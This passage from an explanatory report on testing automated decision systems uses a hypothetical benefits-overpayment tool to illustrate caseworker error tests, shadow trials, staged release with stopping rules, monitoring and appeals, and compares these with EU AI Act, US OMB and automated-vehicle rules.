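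The agency might also use simulated claimants to compare drafts of the letter. It would first have to check that they rank the drafts as real claimants do, and reply at similar rates to them in each group. A simulation would probably miss one of the main problems here, that some letters never reach claimants, because a language model receives every letter sent to it. If the check fails, the agency can still use the simulated claimants to look for confusing wording, but not to estimate how many people will reply.

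### Testing the caseworkers

Suppose that 30% of the tool's flags are right when it is in use. Of 1,000 flags, 300 are right and 700 are wrong. If caseworkers confirm 90% of the overpayments and reject 90% of the wrong flags, the agency will send 270 correct demands and 70 wrong ones:

share of demands that are right = 270 / (270 + 70) = 79%

This is below the required 90%, although the caseworkers are right nine times out of ten. To reach 90%, they could let through no more than 30 of the 700 wrong flags, or 4.3%.

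The agency therefore inserts 300 wrong flags into the caseworkers' normal workload over several months and stops any resulting repayment demand before it goes out. The caseworkers pass if they confirm no more than six, which lets the agency be about 95% confident that they confirm fewer than 4% of wrong flags. A team that truly confirms 1% would pass about 97% of the time. The agency also inserts known overpayments and counts how many the team rejects.

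If the team fails, the agency can give caseworkers more time or better information and repeat the test. The University of York's *Considering human-machine interaction*, guidance for hospitals, suggests what that information might include. In its example, an automatic insulin pump predicts that it will be unable to control a patient's blood sugar and alerts a nurse, who can see why, what the pump has done so far and what it predicts will happen. The benefits tool could similarly show which records conflict and which document would resolve the conflict.

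### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, a system runs on live cases and its outputs are recorded, but no one acts on them. Doctors often call this a silent trial. *The silent trial* describes one for software that predicts which infants have a blockage that makes urine build up in a kidney. On earlier data, the software had a 90% chance of ranking an infant with a blockage above one without, but on new patients this fell to 50%, the same as guessing at random.

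The researchers found that the infants' ages, the side of the affected kidney and the image format had all changed. After they corrected for this, the figure was between 85% and 91% on two further sets of patients. This was only one program, but it shows that software can do well on old data and then fail completely. Nobody's treatment depended on the program at the time. The researchers also learned that patients did not understand how doctors would use the software, which they could not have learned from an accuracy score.

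Hospitals can use the results of a silent trial in a safety case. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes how researchers did this for a program that looks for signs of lung cancer. Radiologists and other doctors did not see its outputs during the trial, and the results helped the team choose the program's settings. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* recommends that teams also use this stage to check accuracy for different groups of patients and document how the software handles difficult inputs, such as images distorted by metal implants.

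The benefits agency runs its tool in shadow mode for three months. Reviewers then examine 400 claims that the tool flagged, 400 that the simple rule flagged and 1,000 that neither flagged, without knowing which group each claim came from. They use payslips and employers' records where possible, to avoid disturbing most claimants. The 1,000 unflagged claims show how many overpayments both methods miss.

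The tool turns out to be right about 23% of its flags, and the rule about 20%. The margin of error for the difference is:

1.96 × √(0.23 × 0.77 / 400 + 0.20 × 0.80 / 400) = 0.057

The tool's advantage is therefore three percentage points, give or take about six. It fails both parts of the pass mark, so the agency should stop. The tool is still more precise than the caseworkers, but the simple rule would provide most of that improvement.

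Suppose the developers find that the old records included notes caseworkers had added after becoming suspicious. The tool had learned to recognise those suspicions, which do not exist yet when a new claim arrives. The developers remove the notes, retrain the tool and run a second shadow trial. This time, the tool is right 30% of the time and the rule 20%, a difference of ten points, give or take six, so the tool passes.

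Each new version needs to be tested on new claims. A version that is no better than the rule still has roughly a one in 40 chance of appearing better by this margin. A team that tried ten such versions would have more than a one in five chance of at least one passing.

The results also have to hold for people the tool is likely to misjudge. If only 40 of the 400 flagged claims come from people with irregular earnings, the margin of error for that group is about 14 points. The agency therefore separately reviews 400 flagged claims from this group, which reduces the margin to about 4.5 points.

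### Staged release and stopping rules

Caseworkers and claimants do not see the flags during a shadow trial, so the trial cannot show how they will respond to them. A staged release extends use in steps, each of which depends on the results of the previous one.

*Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* sets out a sequence of tests for software that helps doctors choose heart drugs. Researchers test it on old data, then on data from other places and periods, then in a silent trial. Next, they run small studies of how often doctors overrule the software and whether it disrupts their work. These studies follow DECIDE-AI, a guideline for reporting early clinical studies of AI. A randomised trial then compares care with and without the software, and monitoring continues after release.

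The benefits agency plans three stages:

| Stage | Claims a month | Minimum length | Check on repayment demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two offices | 1,000 | Three months | An independent reviewer checks every demand before it goes out |
| A quarter of all offices | 5,000 | Six months | Reviewers check 100 demands each month |
| All offices | 20,000 | No fixed end | Reviewers check 100 demands each month |

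The agency chooses at random which offices start using the tool first, so that it can compare them with the others. It also writes down the conditions for suspending the tool. It will do so at once if a flag alone ever stops someone's payment, and also if at least 16 of the 100 demands checked in any month are wrong.

The number 16 is a compromise between stopping a bad tool quickly and not stopping an acceptable one. If the true share of wrong demands were 20%, this rule would stop the tool in the first month about 87% of the time. If the share were exactly 10%, the highest the agency will accept, the rule would stop the tool in about 4% of months, which means a 39% chance of at least one stop over a year of monthly checks. A tool with 5% wrong demands would almost never trigger the rule, so developers should aim well below 10%.

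Starting small also limits the number of people harmed before the agency notices a problem. If 20% of demands were wrong, about 24 people a month would receive a wrong demand in the second stage, compared with 96 if the agency had released the tool everywhere.

Someone whose career does not depend on the project should decide whether a stopping rule has been met. The agency also has to keep enough experienced caseworkers to return to the old method, as Amsterdam did.

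### Monitoring, appeal and repair

After release, the agency continues the monthly checks because it cannot rely on appeals to count its mistakes. Many people who receive a wrong demand will pay it, give up or never see it. The agency also reviews a small random sample of claims that the tool did not flag, because of the selective labels problem.

The agency can test the appeal process before release. Staff submit 50 appeals with known answers, some by telephone and some with a document missing. The process passes if at least 45 reach the right result within ten working days and nobody has to repay money while waiting.

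To repair the harm from a fault, the agency needs to find everyone affected, including people who did not complain. To do this, it needs to record which version of the tool and which data produced each flag. It can rehearse by inventing a fault in one employer's data and giving staff a week to list every claimant it would affect. If they cannot, the agency will not be able to refund people after a real fault.

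Organisations have little evidence to guide them at this stage. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of medical AI in use, found few direct studies of how organisations monitor, adapt and retire their models. It also notes that healthcare has no formal guidance for silent trials. The pass marks in this example are therefore choices that an agency would have to defend, not established standards.

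### Cost and delay

The European Commission estimates that the rules for certain high-risk AI systems will add between €23,850 and €40,400 to the cost of each system (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*). The benefits agency's plan would probably cost more, because its two shadow trials and the extra sample of people with irregular earnings require 4,000 reviews. If each review takes an hour and costs €40, the total is €160,000.

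The evaluation is worth its cost only if there are enough claims. At full scale, the tool would find up to 1,920 more overpayments a year than the simple rule. If each is worth €500, that is up to €960,000 a year, which would cover the cost of the reviews in two months. A small council with 12,000 claims a year would gain only €48,000 a year, so it would need more than three years to recover the cost of the same evaluation. It would do better to use the simple rule or share an evaluation with other councils.

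Agencies can also save money by running the cheapest tests first. *AI as an intervention* recommends silent trials partly because randomised trials are expensive. If a tool can't beat a simple rule in a silent trial, the agency doesn't need to pay for a larger one.

If the agency delayed deployment for six months of shadow trials, its caseworkers would find 1,440 fewer overpayments than the improved tool would have found. Using the simple rule in the meantime would catch 480 of these, provided the agency had checked the rule's assumptions. The agency would still miss the other 960, but it could not have known this without the trials, because the first version of the tool was barely better than the rule.

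The case for deploying quickly is strongest when people are dying for lack of a system and early results are good. An organisation can then shorten the stages or run some of them together. It should still have stopping rules, which take almost no effort to write and matter more when there has been less testing.

### Trials on the public

A staged release is an experiment on benefit claimants, who cannot easily take their claims elsewhere. Releasing an untested system to everyone is also an experiment, but without a comparison group or a plan for stopping. The agency can make a staged release fairer by continuing payments, checking decisions before they take effect and making sure that nobody in the trial is worse off than under the old method.

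The EU's AI Act lets companies test many high-risk systems on the public before release, under conditions set out in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's copy of the amended text. A regulator must approve the plan, but in many cases 30 days without a reply counts as approval. The trial can last six months and be extended once for up to six more. Participants must generally give informed consent and can withdraw at any time, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions.

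These conditions protect people, but requiring consent could distort the results of a fraud or overpayment trial. People who distrust the agency or have something to hide may be more likely to refuse. The agency would then learn mainly how well the tool works on cooperative claimants. It should compare those who agree with those who refuse, as far as the records allow, and treat the first stage of real use as a further test.

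Shadow mode raises a different ethical problem, because following the study plan strictly could leave a patient untreated when the software spots a cancer that a doctor has missed. Researchers should decide in advance who may look at urgent findings and when they must tell the patient's doctor, even if this makes the results slightly less reliable.

### The limits of testing

No evaluation can cover every person and situation. By the 3/n rule, a system that causes no serious harm in 1,000 claims could still have a serious harm rate of three in 1,000. Testing is still necessary, but this uncertainty is a reason to limit what the system can do at first. An agency that finds no serious harm in 1,000 claims might reasonably let the tool request documents from 5,000 people a month, because a mistaken request is easy to correct, but the same evidence would not justify letting it stop their payments.

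Some failures will appear only after release, however good the evaluation was. The last two requirements therefore matter as much as the first six, and evaluators should state what they could not test. For example, if the agency ran its trials in spring, it still does not know how the tool handles people with Christmas jobs, and should plan to check in January.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

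The AI Act became law in 2024, and the EU amended it in July 2026. Since February 2025, it has banned some uses of AI regardless of how accurate the system is. Companies may not sell or use AI to infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons, or to predict solely from a person's profile or personality traits whether they will commit a crime. The Act also bans social scoring when a score based on people's behaviour leads to unjustified or unrelated penalties.

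For systems it classes as high-risk, the Act requires evidence instead. These include software that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for benefits or to reclaim payments, so the agency's tool would probably be covered. They also include software for hiring, credit scoring and monitoring students during exams.

Before release, the developer of a high-risk system must test it against measures and "probabilistic thresholds" defined beforehand. The developer must also record the system's accuracy for particular groups and the assumptions behind its design, including those about the people it is for. The data must suit the place where the system will be used and the behaviour it will encounter there. These duties cover the written list of assumptions well and require pass marks, but do not set them.

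The developer must also make it possible for people to oversee the system, override it and stay aware of automation bias. The organisation using it must assign trained supervisors who have the authority to act. It must monitor the system and suspend it if it appears to present a risk. Public bodies must assess the effects on people's rights before first use and plan how to handle complaints. But the Act does not explicitly require anyone to measure how many errors the supervisors catch.

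Most of these requirements are not yet in force. As Osborne Clarke explains, the 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits and hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) attributes the postponement to delays in writing technical standards and setting up national authorities, which had made compliance harder than expected.

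Those standards are supposed to tell developers how to meet the requirements. By October 2026, only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, since updated). Developers therefore have little official guidance on what threshold is appropriate.

Critics disagree about whether the Act demands too much. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that it overregulates and asks too much of high-risk systems, and that the amendment mainly bought time. The objection has some merit for a small organisation with a low-stakes tool. However, the duties Raposo considers excessive leave out several of the most informative tests. One of these is a comparison with a simple rule, which may cost less than the paperwork.

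The Act has two gaps that matter when automated systems misjudge people. First, high-risk systems already in use before the new dates are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A benefits tool released in 2026 could therefore run for almost four years before these duties applied. Second, the Act covers only systems that infer how to produce their outputs. Robodebt followed a rule that people had written, so the Act would probably not have applied to it.

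### What US federal rules require

The United States has no equivalent law for private companies, but the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets rules for federal agencies. In *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, Friedler and Selbst (2026) trace the rules to a decade of work by campaigners, companies and academics. The Biden and Trump administrations each issued a memo listing practices that agencies must have in place before they use AI. The current memo, from April 2025, applies to "high-impact AI", OMB's term for AI that could have significant effects when deployed.

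Agencies must test such systems before deployment in a way that simulates expected real-world results, as Mondaq's *White House Memorandum Elaborates on Prior Executive Order* explains. FairNow, which sells compliance software, lists the other main practices required of agencies. They must assess a system's purpose, data, costs and likely effects, and obtain an independent review. They must also monitor the system, train and assess its operators, provide human oversight and offer people a consistent way to appeal.

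The memo's appeal requirement is clearer than the EU's. The AI Act requires public bodies to plan for complaints but does not create a general right to have someone reconsider the decision. But a later administration can replace the memo, which is an instruction to agencies, while the EU would have to amend its law.

Agencies had until April 2026, a period of 365 days, to document that they complied. They can also grant waivers, which they must track, report to OMB and disclose to the public, according to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*. A waiver lets an agency use a high-impact system that does not meet the requirements.

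The memo covers only federal agencies, so it would not have applied to many of the American systems that have misjudged people. Michigan's unemployment agency, for example, is a state agency, and most of the courts that use risk scores are state courts.

The two sets of rules compare with the eight requirements as follows:

| Requirement | EU AI Act, high-risk systems | US memo, high-impact systems |
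|---|---|---|
| Written assumptions about people | Yes | Partly, through the impact assessment |
| Comparison with a simple rule and current practice | No | Not explicitly |
| Estimate of how predictable the behaviour is | No | No |
| Trials with the people affected | Allowed but not required | Tests must reflect real use, but may be simulated |
| Validation of simulators | No specific duty | No specific duty |
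| Test of the supervisor | Training and design, but no measured test | Training and assessment, but no test with known errors |
| Shadow mode, staged release and stopping rules | Pass marks before release, and suspension if a risk appears | No specific duty |
| Monitoring, appeal and repair | Monitoring and repair, with limited rights of appeal | Monitoring and appeal |

### Rules for automated vehicles

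EU vehicle regulators must take the AI Act's high-risk duties into account when they write their own rules, but those duties do not apply directly to cars. Under a separate 2022 EU regulation on fully automated vehicles, authorities audit the manufacturer's safety argument and test the vehicle on tracks and roads, and the manufacturer has to report on safety after release. The manufacturer must also show that any simulation it relies on is credible, which neither the AI Act nor the US memo specifically requires.

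American vehicle law has traditionally relied more on action after release. Manufacturers themselves certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, and NHTSA can investigate and seek a recall if something goes wrong. Companies must also report certain crashes involving automated driving. This system exposed Waymo's school bus problem, but only after the violations had begun. Some states also require permits and set their own conditions.

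Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires safety principles under which self-driving cars will be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This standard is stricter than Waymo's comparison with average drivers, but harder to measure. The government plans to have the full scheme in place in 2027.

None of these rules explicitly requires developers to estimate how predictable people's behaviour is, to show that a complex model beats a simple one, or to insert known errors and count how many the supervisor catches. A public body can require all three in its contract with a supplier. For example, it could pay for the benefits tool only after a successful shadow trial and keep the right to publish the results if the tool fails.
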